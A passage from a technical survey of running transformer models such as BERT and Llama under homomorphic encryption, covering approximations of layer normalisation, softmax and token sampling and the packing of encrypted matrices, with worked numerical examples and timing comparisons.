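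The owner can also rescale the input. NEXUS avoids dividing by d early on, so it takes the inverse square root of Σ(d·xⱼ − Σxₖ)², which equals d³σ². With d = 768 and a variance of 0.5, that is about 226 million. *MOAI* concludes that this formula cannot work for BERT-base. It instead takes the inverse square root of dσ² after attention and of σ² after the feed-forward layer, and corrects for the difference afterwards. The NEXUS formula may be one cause of the large relative errors that Xu and colleagues found.

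Some normalisations need fewer iterations than others. *HEAT* (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model so that it learns a separate iteration count for each nonlinear function while its weights adapt to the errors. On encrypted GPT-2, this cut iterations by a factor of 3.1, bootstraps by 1.6 and total time by 1.4. Bootstraps fell less than iterations because saving a level helps only if it removes a whole bootstrap. *Euston* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Its nonlinear functions run up to 165.7 times faster than those in NEXUS, but the whole system is only 8.8 times faster.

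### Avoiding the inverse square root

Powerformer, a retrained version of BERT-base, replaces layer normalisation with a linear function called Batch LN. Ordinary batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations fixed during training, so when the model runs, the normalisation is only a known scale and shift. The model's owner can merge these into the neighbouring weights, and the layer needs no inverse square root. On an A100, Powerformer's two normalisations take 0.7 seconds over all 12 layers, compared with 11.2 seconds in THOR.

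The larger saving is in bootstrapping. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own matrix algorithms with both sets of functions, bootstrapping took 228 seconds with the original functions and 103 with Powerformer's. Some of the difference comes from Powerformer's simpler softmax, and the two runs used different level budgets.

Like the linear substitute in THE-X, Batch LN cannot adjust to a token with an unusual spread, and it needs retraining by distillation. In Llama, a fixed scale would pass massive activations on to the next layer. Real normalisation may also help contain approximation errors. MOAI keeps it, and its errors grew over the first six or seven layers of BERT-base and then levelled off.

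*ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses DelayNorm, which avoids homomorphic division. The name suggests that the server postpones the division. This works for matrix products, because multiplying x − μ by the next weight matrix and then dividing by σ gives the same result as dividing first. If so, the server can't postpone the division for long, because GELU(x/σ) doesn't equal GELU(x)/σ, and adding the block's input requires both terms to be on the same scale.

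DelayNorm and a softmax that uses a precomputed maximum together reduced bootstrapping by up to 46%. ELLMo ran encrypted BERT-tiny 1.4 times faster than earlier systems and lost 0 to 1.5% accuracy on SST-2, MRPC and RTE. As with THE-X, results from BERT-tiny are weak evidence about larger models.

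## Replacing softmax in attention and at the output

GELU and the inverse square root each take one number and return one number. Softmax takes a whole row of scores and returns a row of weights, and every weight depends on every score:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The server first computes the exponential of each score, which takes 196,608 exponentials in one BERT-base layer. It then sums each row, which requires rotations because the entries lie in different slots. Finally, it divides each exponential by its row's encrypted sum. In Fan and colleagues' trial of THOR-style packing on Llama-3-8B, softmax took 4.82 of the 5.32 seconds spent on nonlinear functions in one layer.

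In practice, ordinary software adds a fourth step. It subtracts the row's largest score from every score in the row, so that no exponential exceeds 1. This doesn't change the result, because subtracting the same number m from every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−m). Without this step, a score of 39, the largest that Park and colleagues measured in an unmodified Llama, would give an exponential of nearly 10¹⁷.

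The subtraction also makes the division easier. It makes the largest exponential exactly 1, so a row of 128 exponentials sums to between 1 and 128, and the server has to compute reciprocals only on that range.

Under encryption, finding the largest score is harder than the rest of the function put together. The server can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½(a − b) · sign(a − b)

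and run a knockout tournament over the row. For 128 scores this takes seven rounds. With the 16-level sign function from NEXUS, each round uses 17 levels, so the tournament would use 119, about nine times the budget between two bootstraps in THOR. Designs for encrypted softmax differ mainly in how they avoid the maximum, the division or both.

### Exponentials first, then a division

NEXUS stays close to the formula. It computes the exponential by repeated squaring and then divides. The usual squaring method relies on

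exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ).

With k = 6, the server divides the score x by 64, adds 1 and squares the result six times, which uses seven levels. For x = −1 this gives 0.365, close to the exact exponential, 0.368. For x = −10 both values are almost zero. The method works only on a limited interval. At x = −128 the value before squaring is −1, so the final result is 1 instead of almost 0, and at x = −150 it is about 160 million.

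The server can use Goldschmidt's iteration from the previous section for the division. If it has subtracted the true maximum and divides the sum by 128, the input lies between 0.008 and 1, and ten factors reduce the relative error to at most 0.03%.

This can become inaccurate when the server guesses the maximum. If the server subtracts a constant that is 4.6 too high for a row, every exponential in that row is 100 times too small, and so is their sum. If one score dominates the row, the same ten factors then leave an error of 92%, and the attention weights add up to 0.08 instead of 1. More iterations would reduce the error, but each one uses another level.

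### Doubling the scores round by round

Cho, Hanrot and colleagues published a way around this problem in 2024. The server computes softmax for scores that it has scaled down a long way, which is easy because they all lie close together. It then recovers the result for the original scores by doubling them several times, using the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

The identity holds because exp(2xᵢ) is the square of exp(xᵢ), and the old denominators cancel. For the scores (0, 1), softmax gives (0.269, 0.731). The squares are 0.072 and 0.534, which sum to 0.607. Dividing each by that sum gives (0.119, 0.881), which is the softmax of (0, 2).

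The full procedure, as Park and colleagues and Fan and colleagues implement it, has three steps:

1. Subtract a constant so that all scores lie between −M and 0.
2. Divide the scores by 2ᵏ and apply a polynomial for the exponential.
3. Repeat k times: add up the squares of the row, compute the inverse square root of that sum, multiply the row by it, and square every entry.

The third step divides before squaring, which gives the same result as the identity and needs an inverse square root instead of a reciprocal.

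The number of rounds is

k = log₂ M − log₂(ln n), rounded up,

where n is the length of the row. This shrinks the scores until the lowest is no less than −ln n, where the exponential is 1/n. For 128 tokens, ln n is 4.85, and a score range of 64 gives 6 − 2.28 = 3.72, so the server needs four rounds. The table follows three scores, 0, −8 and −64, through those rounds. After division by 16 they are 0, −0.5 and −4.

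| Stage | Sum of squares | Weight of 0 | Weight of −8 | Weight of −64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.018 |
| Round 1 | 1.368 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0002 |
| Round 2 | 0.606 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0000 |
| Round 3 | 0.790 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0000 |
| Round 4 | 0.965 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |

The sum of squares stays between 0.6 and 1.4 throughout, even though the exponentials of the original scores differ by a factor of about 10²⁸. After the first round the weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is between 1/n, when all the weights are equal, and 1, when one token has all the weight. The server therefore knows in advance what interval the inverse square root has to cover.

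Park and colleagues note that only the last round has to be accurate. If the inverse square root is 5% too large in an earlier round, every entry of the row grows by the same factor, and the next round divides that factor out.

### A wide track and a narrow track

In each round the server needs only one inverse square root per row. The 196,608 scores of a BERT-base layer fill six ciphertexts, but they belong to 1,536 rows, so the row sums take up under 5% of one ciphertext. Cho and colleagues therefore split the work into two tracks. The main track holds all the scores and computes the exponential, the multiplications by the inverse square root and the squarings. The auxiliary track holds one sum per row and computes the inverse square root, including any bootstrapping it needs.

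The main track uses two levels per round, plus those for the exponential. Park and colleagues use two rounds and a degree-15 polynomial for the exponential, which makes 2 × 2 + 4 = 8 levels, compared with 13 in the original design. The main track therefore never has to bootstrap during softmax. In their system, refreshing all of a layer's scores once would take hundreds of bootstraps, whereas the 4,096 row sums fit into a single ciphertext.

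Fan and colleagues' measurements show how much time the narrow track saves. Over 32 layers, their inverse-square-root polynomials for softmax have a total degree of 6,976, compared with 279 for their exponential polynomials. In a layer with two rounds, however, the inverse square roots took about 0.06 seconds and the exponentials 0.07.

Some published level counts for this method are much higher than eight. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) gives up to 52 for Cho and colleagues' algorithm, probably because that count follows the longest chain of multiplications, which passes through the auxiliary track in every round. Both counts are useful, since the longer chain determines how often the auxiliary track must bootstrap, but those bootstraps act on few ciphertexts.

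Using few rounds makes each inverse square root harder to approximate, and Park and colleagues need polynomials of degree 128, which they evaluate using the empty slots. Any polynomial of even degree with a positive leading coefficient equals U² + V² − m, where U and V have at most half its degree and m is a constant. For example, x⁴ + x² − 5 is (x²)² + (x)² − 5. The server copies the input into an unused half of the slots, evaluates U in one half and V in the other, and squares both with a single multiplication. It then rotates by half the length, adds, and subtracts m. Repeating the split reduces the number of slow operations from about the square root of the degree to about its logarithm. In their experiments, this lost roughly one bit of precision per level, which a slightly larger scaling factor can offset.

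Newton's method would take fewer operations than an ordinary high-degree polynomial, but it uses more levels, so the auxiliary track might have to bootstrap more often.

### A public constant instead of the maximum

The doubling method still needs a constant to subtract in its first step. Fan and colleagues estimate one from sample text and publish it as a parameter of the model. If the constant is at least as large as the row's true maximum, the result is the exact softmax apart from the polynomial errors. If it is too small, some scores become positive and fall outside the interval on which the polynomial approximates the exponential. If it is far too large, the polynomial must cover a wider interval, which may require another round.

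A constant that is somewhat too large does little harm here, unlike in the direct method. With two rounds, the server divides the scores by four before taking exponentials, so a constant that is 7 too large makes the first exponentials about 6 times too small, compared with 1,100 times without the scaling. The first normalisation corrects this error.

The number of rounds varies by layer. In Fan and colleagues' implementation of Llama-3-8B, most layers need two rounds, layers 2 and 14 need three, layers 0 and 1 need four, and layer 31, the last, needs five. By the formula above, two rounds cover a range of about 19 for 128 tokens, and five cover 155. In the last layer, scores vary so much that Fan and colleagues use a separate constant for each attention head, but all the heads still use the same number of rounds because they share ciphertexts. Each extra round uses more levels, so layers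 with more rounds also need more bootstraps.

Fan and colleagues also narrow the interval for the inverse square root, by measuring the sums of squares in every round and adding a margin. Llama's sums usually cover much less than the theoretical range from 1/n to 1, so the narrower interval allows polynomials of lower degree, but it no longer guarantees that every sum falls inside it. For example, a row that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens has a sum of squares of 0.008, which could fall outside the interval if no calibration text contained such a row.

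Guzelhan and colleagues use a similar shortcut in ELLMo. *CGF-Softmax* describes further variants. EncryptedLLM takes a fixed maximum from training data and needs 22 levels for the smallest GPT-2 and 30 for the large version. Tricycle and ARION, both tested on BERT models, estimate an upper bound on the expected maximum from statistics and use 17 and 14 levels respectively. The largest of 128 normally distributed scores, for example, is on average at most 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. A bound like this adapts to each row, since the server can compute a row's mean and variance under encryption. Because it bounds the average maximum, a row with an unusually high score can exceed it.

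### Removing the division with a formula for the sum

*CGF-Softmax* goes further and removes the division too. The sum of exponentials equals n times their average. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(x) is exp(μ + σ²/2). Substituting this into softmax turns the division into a subtraction inside the exponential:

softmax(x)ᵢ ≈ exp(xᵢ − μ − σ²/2 − ln n)

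The name comes from the cumulant generating function, the logarithm of the average of exp(tx). The mean and half the variance are the first two terms of its expansion at t = 1, and the method drops the rest.

For the scores (0, 1), the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, and the formula gives (0.268, 0.727), close to the exact (0.269, 0.731). The ratio between any two weights in a row is exact, because every weight in the row has the same error factor. Scaling is also simpler than in the doubling method. The server divides the exponent by 2ᵏ, applies the exponential and squares the result k times, without normalising in between.

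The whole function uses 7 to 10 levels. On a 256×256 matrix with scores between −128 and 0, it took 3.25 seconds on eight processor threads, while Cho and colleagues' method took 107.65 seconds, 33 times as long. Most of the difference is due to bootstrapping, which takes about 14 seconds each time in that software and which the new formula doesn't need. A fast graphics processor would probably narrow the gap by reducing bootstrapping's share of the running time.

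The approximation fails when a few scores are much larger than the others. For example, if a row has one score of 10 and 127 scores of 0, the exact weight of the token with the score of 10 is 0.994. The mean is 0.08 and the variance is 0.78, so the formula gives exp(4.68), or about 108. The positive exponent is also outside the interval on which the polynomial approximates the exponential. Rows like this are common in large language models, where attention sinks receive most of the weight.

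*CGF-Softmax* deals with this by fine-tuning. In DeiT-Base, an image model, fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of the sum of the third and fourth terms, the largest that the formula drops, from 6.81 to 3.85. The paper concludes that the dropped terms hardly matter, but they belong in an exponent, and exp(3.85) is about 47. Unless later terms cancel them, many rows must still have weights that add up to something far from 1. The model has probably learned to work with such weights. The paper also proves that the error vanishes as rows get longer, but the proof covers the full function, not the two-term version that the server computes.

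After five epochs (passes over the training data) of further training, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was still within one percentage point of exact softmax on three classification tasks. Several image models also stayed within 1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. If a model has to be fine-tuned for a task anyway, the formula can be put in first and requires no extra training. Three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning in this order gave accuracies of 87.09%, 92.04% and 93.00% on the same three tasks. None of these tests involved generating text.

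### Powers instead of exponentials

Other designs give up on reproducing softmax and train the model to work with a function that is easier to compute. Power-Softmax replaces the exponentials with an even power:

xᵢᵖ / Σⱼ xⱼᵖ

Raising a number to a small power takes two or three levels, but the division remains and limits the speed-up. An even power also removes the sign, so a score of −10 gets more weight than a score of 2.

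Powerformer, the retrained BERT-base whose normalisation appeared in the previous section, also removes the division. It replaces softmax with BPMax, which computes (xᵢ + c)ᵖ with an odd power p and divides by a fixed number taken from data. The model's owner can merge that number into other known factors. BPMax uses only two levels in the settings tested in *CGF-Softmax*.

A shifted power roughly approximates an exponential. When p equals c, (x + c)ᵖ is proportional to (1 + x/c)ᶜ, which is the squaring formula from above with a small exponent. The cube in THE-X's softmax formula works the same way. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, with c = 5 and p = 7, the powers give weights of 0.70, 0.24 and 0.07 after exact normalisation, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for softmax. Scores below −c produce negative weights. With a fixed denominator, the weights in a row don't add up to 1, so a row of high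 scores produces larger outputs than a row of low scores.

Powerformer lost almost no accuracy on BERT. The *CGF-Softmax* team retrained Llama-3.2-1B with BPMax, searching a wider range of p and c than the original study and training for up to 20 epochs, with these results:

| Task | Classes | Exact softmax | CGF-softmax | BPMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinc150, sorting user requests | 150 | 86.67% | 87.02% | 81.40% |
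| Banking77, sorting bank customers' questions | 77 | 92.99% | 92.86% | 91.13% |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 93.11% | 92.43% | 87.15% |

The largest loss is on the two-class task, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the difference from BERT. The two models also differ in size and architecture, and the comparison comes from a team with a competing method. The team says BPMax and Power-Softmax may be good enough for small models on simple tasks.

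They also tried a version of their own formula that uses only two levels, as BPMax does. It replaces the exponential with the straight line e⁻³ · (x + 4) before training begins. This line is negative for every input below −4, yet the model did better with it than with BPMax on all three tasks. Fine-tuning for classification can evidently make up for a very crude attention function.

### Sigmoids and Gaussian kernels

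Sigmoid attention avoids the sum altogether. It gives each token the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−(x + b))),

which depends only on that token's score and a fixed bias b. The server needs no rotations, no maximum and no division, and evaluates a single polynomial on each score. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ENSI*, use this function with BitNet, a Llama-like model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. They give the bias as the logarithm of the sequence length, but it has to be negative to work as intended. With 2,048 tokens and b = −7.6, a score of 0 gets a weight of about 1/2,048, the same as in a softmax row of equal scores. With b = +7.6 it would get 0.9995, and almost every token would have full weight.

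The function uses five levels. On one processor core it ran 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the softmax in NEXUS, for example taking 279 milliseconds instead of 635 for 1,024 values. The gain for a whole model is smaller. In He and colleagues' breakdown of a 700-million-parameter model, computing the attention weights took 94 seconds, and the two encrypted matrix products around them took 831 seconds.

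He et al. describe sigmoid attention as a replacement that needs no retraining. On BitNet with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 72.12% to 71.26% on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and from 56.57% to 55.08% on SST. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, it fell from 71.65% to 65.89%. PIQA offers two choices per question, so guessing scores 50% and the encrypted version lost about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Other approximations in the system contribute to these losses. One likely cause is that adding a constant to every score in a row leaves softmax unchanged but changes every sigmoid weight, so training with softmax does not push the model to keep its scores centred.

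Donghwan Rho and co-workers used a Gaussian kernel instead, in work on an encryption-friendly language model from 2025. In its simplest form, the weight for a query q and a key k is exp(−‖q − k‖²/2). The exponent is never positive, so the weight never exceeds 1 and the server needs neither a maximum nor a division. Expanding the square shows how this relates to ordinary attention:

−‖q − k‖²/2 = q·k − ‖q‖²/2 − ‖k‖²/2

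The first term is the usual score. The second depends only on the query and normalises the row in a fixed way. The third penalises long keys, unlike softmax, so the same weights produce different attention. He and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on retraining, and *CGF-Softmax* lists it among the replacements that reduce accuracy.

### Choosing the next token

After the last block, a text-generating model multiplies its final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives one score per possible next token. In the simplest protocol, the server sends the encrypted scores to the client. Llama-3-8B has 128,256 scores, which fill four ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each. The client decrypts them and picks a token by any rule, so the server doesn't need to approximate softmax at the output. Park and colleagues leave token sampling out of their Llama system, and Fan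 and colleagues time only the processing of the prompt.

Sending the scores to the client requires one exchange per generated token and exposes the information in the scores. Zhang and colleagues worry about membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to find out whether a certain text was in its training data. They therefore have the NEXUS server compute the argmax, the position of the highest score, under encryption, so the client learns only which token scored highest. This protection matters less for a model with public weights, because anyone can compute the scores.

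The best earlier method, from a system called Phoenix, needs one sign evaluation and one rotation per score. That works for an image classifier with 1,000 labels, but BERT's vocabulary would require 30,522 of each and Llama-3-8B's would require 128,256. NEXUS needs log₂ m + 1 of each for m scores, which rounds up to 16 for BERT and 18 for Llama.

These counts fit a tournament that runs in all slots at once. The server compares the vector of scores with a copy rotated by one slot and keeps the larger value in every slot. It repeats this with rotations by 2, 4, 8 and so on, and after 15 rounds every slot holds the maximum score over BERT's whole vocabulary. The server then uses one last sign evaluation to compare each original score with the maximum, which gives a one-hot vector with a 1 where they are equal and 0 elsewhere.

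There are few operations, but they run one after another. With 16 levels per sign function, the 16 evaluations for BERT use at least 256 levels, so the server has to bootstrap many times for each token. The sign function's imprecision near zero also matters more here than in GELU, where it does little harm. If the scores have absolute values up to 30 and the best two differ by 0.001, the difference is about 0.00003 after scaling to the interval from −1 to 1. The sign function turns that into at most 0.22 instead of 1, so the result is a mixture of the two tokens.

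### Why encrypted sampling can produce the wrong tokens

Chatbots usually pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, often from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. Making the shortlist requires many comparisons, so in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), Rho, Seo and colleagues sample from the full distribution instead. The server computes running totals of the probabilities, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and looks for the first total that exceeds it.

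Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with running totals 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and that r is 0.5. Subtracting r from the totals gives −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A step function that maps negative numbers to 0 and positive ones to 1 turns these into (0, 1, 1, 1). The server shifts a copy of this vector by one place to get (0, 0, 1, 1), subtracts the copy from 1 to get (1, 1, 0, 0), and multiplies that by the original vector. The result, (0, 1, 0, 0), selects the second token. Apart from the step function, this takes only a product with a known matrix, one rotation and one ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication.

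A polynomial has to approximate the step function, and a polynomial cannot jump. If r is 0.69, the second difference is only 0.01, and the polynomial might return 0.6 instead of 1. The final vector would then be (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0). Rho and colleagues prove that no polynomial removes this error entirely.

The error matters because the server continues generating without the client. The choice of token is encrypted, so the server cannot look up its embedding and instead multiplies the embedding matrix by the one-hot vector. With the vector above, the next input to the model is 60% of one token's embedding plus 40% of its neighbour's. Neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary list are usually unrelated. In Llama-2-7B, for example, "connection" is between the German word "zurück" and "Active". The client decrypts the vectors at the end and picks the largest entry in each, so it would get a sensible word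 even where the model had continued from a meaningless blend.

Such blends are rare for any one token, but they accumulate. If the polynomial is unreliable within 0.001 of a boundary and ten tokens share almost all the probability, about 2% of draws land in an unreliable zone. A text of 1,500 tokens would then contain about 30 blends, each of which influences everything after it. In one of Rho and colleagues' examples, the answer to "Please introduce yourself" begins with a few half-coherent sentences and then repeats the token "MS" over and over.

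Part of the remedy is to apply 3x² − 2x³ to every entry, which pushes values near 0 toward 0 and values near 1 toward 1. In one case it raised the largest entry from 0.929 to 0.986. In a worse case, where the entries added up to 3.96, it brought the total down to 1.05 but left the two largest entries at 0.44 and 0.40. So the function corrects the size of a badly mixed embedding but doesn't separate the tokens in it.

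The other part is to reorder the vocabulary so that neighbours have similar meanings. This is a travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points, which here are the token embeddings. An exact solution is impractical for tens of thousands of tokens, so Rho and colleagues repeatedly move to the nearest unused token. "Connection" is then among "connect", "extension" and their capitalised forms. The average cosine similarity between neighbours, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose from 0.024 to 0.271. The model's owner reorders the list once, and the server does no extra work under encryption. A blend of "connect" and "connection" is still an error, but the model can usually continue from it.

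Rho and colleagues report that reordering prevents the collapse and makes the text more coherent. They ran the sampling algorithm on unencrypted data because encrypted runs would have taken too much computation. They used a single prompt, and GPT-4 graded the results. They kept the sampling temperature at 1. A lower temperature would make the distribution more peaked and blends rarer, but it multiplies the scores by a larger factor, which widens the range that the softmax before the sampling step must cover.

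## Packing and multiplying encrypted matrices

The matrix products between the nonlinear functions need no approximation, but they need rotations and masks to bring the right numbers into the same slot. The packing determines how many rotations and masks a product takes. It also determines how many ciphertexts and encoded weights the server has to handle, which matters just as much for a model the size of Llama.

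### The diagonal method

A numerical example shows why the diagonal method from the first section works. Suppose the server knows a matrix A with the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and holds an encryption of x = (1, 2, 3). The product Ax is (14, 32, 50). Entry i of the product is the sum of aᵢⱼxⱼ over all columns j. Writing j as i + k, and wrapping around after the last column, gives

(Ax)ᵢ = Σₖ aᵢ,ᵢ₊ₖ · xᵢ₊ₖ.

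For a fixed k, slot i needs one weight from the k-th diagonal of A and the entry of x k places after the i-th. Rotating x by k puts the right entry in every slot at once.

| k | Diagonal of A | x rotated by k | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5, 9) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 10, 27) |
| 1 | (2, 6, 7) | (2, 3, 1) | (4, 18, 7) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 8) | (3, 1, 2) | (9, 4, 16) |
| Sum | | | (14, 32, 50) |

A real ciphertext has 32,768 slots, so rotating x left by one slot would move its first entry to the last slot instead of slot 3. Storing x twice in a row, as (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 0, ...), keeps the right entries in the first three slots.

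### Baby steps and giant steps

The baby-step giant-step method needs far fewer rotations than one per diagonal. It uses the fact that rotating by 5 is the same as rotating by 1 and then by 4, and that rotating a slot-by-slot product gives the same result as multiplying the rotated factors. Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, illustrate it with a 4×4 matrix that holds the numbers 1 to 16 row by row, and x = (1, 2, 3, 4):

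1. The server rotates x by one, which gives (2, 3, 4, 1).
2. It multiplies the first two diagonals by x and by the rotated x, and adds: (1, 6, 11, 16) ⊙ (1, 2, 3, 4) + (2, 7, 12, 13) ⊙ (2, 3, 4, 1) = (5, 33, 81, 77).
3. It does the same with the other two diagonals, after shifting them back by two places: (9, 14, 3, 8) ⊙ (1, 2, 3, 4) + (10, 15, 4, 5) ⊙ (2, 3, 4, 1) = (29, 73, 25, 37).
4. It rotates this second sum by two, which gives (25, 37, 29, 73), and adds it to the first. The result is (30, 70, 110, 150), which is Ax.

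The server rotates encrypted data at two stages instead of three. It knows the weights, so shifting the diagonals in step 3 needs no key switch. For a width of 768, using 24 small steps and 32 large ones reduces the number of rotations from 768 to 56, or from 767 to 54 without counting rotations by zero.

The small steps all rotate the same ciphertext, so the server can save time by decomposing it into smaller pieces once for all the rotations, a technique called hoisting. Zhang and colleagues, who built MOAI, found that the three parts of a rotation (moving the coefficients, decomposing the ciphertext, and applying the evaluation key) take time in a ratio of about 1 : 40 : 80. They estimate that hoisting saves 16% to 26% when a ciphertext is rotated many times, but at most 1.6% of MOAI's total time.

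Garimella and colleagues compared the grouped diagonal method with a row-by-row method, which multiplies x by each row (or several rows at once) and then adds up the slots by repeated rotation. For the first feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B, the row method takes 24,579 rotations and the diagonal method takes 272. The running times for one token were 947 and 69 seconds, respectively. The gap was smaller for GPT-2, at 50 and 16 seconds. The row method uses two levels instead of one, but it needs evaluation keys only for rotations by powers of two.

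### When the server knows neither matrix

Both factors are encrypted in the query-key scores and in the product of attention weights and values, so every slot-by-slot multiplication needs a key switch. The grouping trick also needs a key switch to shift each diagonal back, a step that needs none when the diagonals are unencrypted.

Garimella and colleagues tested a simple algorithm that writes the product of two d×d matrices as a sum of d outer products. For each outer product, the server masks out a column of the first matrix and a row of the second, copies both across the whole matrix by rotating and adding, and multiplies the results. The algorithm uses two levels and 2d(1 + log₂ d) − 2 rotations, which is 894 rotations for 64×64 matrices. Multiplying matrices of that size took 67 seconds when the inputs were at level 2 and 172 seconds at level 10, because a ciphertext with more levels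 left has more primes to process. Designers therefore try to do these products when few levels remain.

A 2018 method known as JKLS, after its authors' initials, needs only a few rotations for each of the d steps. It first shifts row i of A left by i places and column j of B up by j places. The server then multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, shifts the columns of the first by one and the rows of the second by one, multiplies again, and so on, adding up all the results. For example, take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

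- After the initial shifts, A has the rows (1, 2) and (4, 3), and B has the rows (5, 8) and (7, 6). Their entrywise product has the rows (5, 16) and (28, 18).
- After one more shift, A has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (7, 6) and (5, 8). Their entrywise product has the rows (14, 6) and (15, 32).
- The sum has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is AB.

This takes three levels, one each for the initial shifts, the masks in the column shifts and the multiplication. Park and colleagues use it for the encrypted part of Llama's attention, where each of the 32 heads multiplies matrices of only 128×128.

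They reduced the method to one level for the products between private queries and the keys and values of public tokens. The server knows the public matrix, so it can shift that matrix without using a level. The encrypted matrix still needs its initial shift, but Park and colleagues showed that if it starts with the shift applied twice, the product comes out with the shift applied once. Attention has two such products in a row, so they apply the shift twice while adding the position information, before the first product, and each product removes one shift. The softmax between the products still works because the shift only rotates the scores within each group that softmax handles together.

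### From NEXUS to MOAI and STIP

In BERT-base, one column of a query matrix has 128 numbers, one per token. A ciphertext that held only one such column would have 99.6% of its slots empty.

NEXUS reduced the amount of data the client has to send. The client packs many numbers into each ciphertext, and the server expands it into many ciphertexts, each with a single number repeated in every slot. Multiplying one of these by a row of weights gives that number's contribution to the whole output row, but the expansion takes many rotations. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the output format of one NEXUS step doesn't match the input format of the next, and that neither the paper nor the code includes the conversions, so the published times don't include them.

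THOR, by Moon and colleagues, works with matrix diagonals throughout. A diagonal of a matrix product is a sum of products of diagonals, so the output of one multiplication can be the input to the next. THOR interleaves the matching diagonals of several attention heads and puts 16 neighbouring diagonals into each ciphertext, which fills the empty slots. It also computes some products in transposed form, which moves rotations from the encrypted input to the weights. In attention, it adds up partial results before rotating them, so one rotation serves several. It still has to transpose, copy and mask encrypted matrices between steps.

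MOAI removes these conversions by alternating between two formats. Each ciphertext first holds one column of X, that is, one of the 768 features for all tokens. The server then needs no rotations to multiply by known weights, because each output column is a weighted sum of input columns:

column j of XW = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · (column i of X).

Each weight multiplies a whole ciphertext as a single constant, so the server doesn't have to encode a vector of weights either.

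The queries Q and keys K come out in columns too. Multiplying column i of Q by column i of K rotated by j, and adding over all i, gives diagonal j of QKᵀ. This layout suits softmax, which sums over each row. For three tokens, the diagonals are (s₀₀, s₁₁, s₂₂), (s₀₁, s₁₂, s₂₀) and (s₀₂, s₁₀, s₂₁). Adding the three ciphertexts gives the sum of row 0 in the first slot, row 1 in the second and row 2 in the third, without a rotation. The server can then use the diagonal method to multiply the weights by the values, which are still in columns, and the result is again in columns. Layer normalisation needs no rotations either, because the features of a token are in the same slot of different ciphertexts.

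To fill the empty slots, MOAI processes 256 texts together. The order of the values in the slots affects how many operations it takes to rotate them. If a ciphertext holds (x₀, x₁, x₂, y₀, y₁, y₂), rotating x and y separately by one place takes two rotations and two masks. If it holds (x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), a single rotation by two places gives (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₀, y₀), in which x and y have each moved by one place.

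Zhang and colleagues count 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products in BERT-base with MOAI, compared with 16,740 for Powerformer, 22,224 for THOR and at least 221,184 for NEXUS. All of MOAI's rotations come from the two products of encrypted matrices. MOAI's count is an average over a batch of 256 texts, and a single text would take as many operations as the full batch. THOR's packing fills its ciphertexts with one text, so it suits a user who wants one answer.

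*STIP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on a full batch. With 32 texts of 128 tokens, a column fills 4,096 of the 32,768 slots, which leaves room for seven more, so STIP packs several columns into each ciphertext. It also uses the slots' imaginary parts. Putting neighbouring attention heads in the real and imaginary parts doubles the throughput of the projections, and computing two outputs at once in the two parts halves the rotations needed to multiply encrypted matrices. On BERT-base, STIP ran 8.5 times as fast as Euston with 32 texts and 2.3 times as fast as MOAI with 256. Packing accounts for only some of the speedup, since STIP also replaces softmax with a Gaussian kernel and avoids the inverse in one of the normalisations.

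Gains from layout alone can be modest. *PriTran* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the layouts for small BERT models on ordinary processors. Products with known weights were 29.3% faster on average than in an earlier system, products of encrypted matrices 22.2% faster, and whole runs 24.1% faster.

### Encoding the weights of a large model

When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's packing to Llama-3-8B, preparing the encoded weights became the main bottleneck, as the first section mentioned. They timed layer 16 with a 128-token prompt on an H100:

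| Part of the layer | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 5.44 |
| Query-key scores | 4.83 |
| Softmax | 4.82 |
| Attention weights times values | 1.95 |
| Output projection | 5.39 |
| Feed-forward expansion, two matrices | 19.69 |
| SiLU | 0.40 |
| Feed-forward reduction | 7.50 |
| Both normalisations | 0.10 |
| Bootstrapping, position encoding, layout changes and unassigned time | 9.12 |
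| Total | 59.24 |

The two products of encrypted matrices took only 6.78 of the 44.80 seconds spent on matrix products, because they are small. For 128 tokens, they involve about 134 million scalar multiplications, compared with about 27.9 billion for the projections. Per scalar multiplication, the encrypted products took about 37 times as long as the projections.

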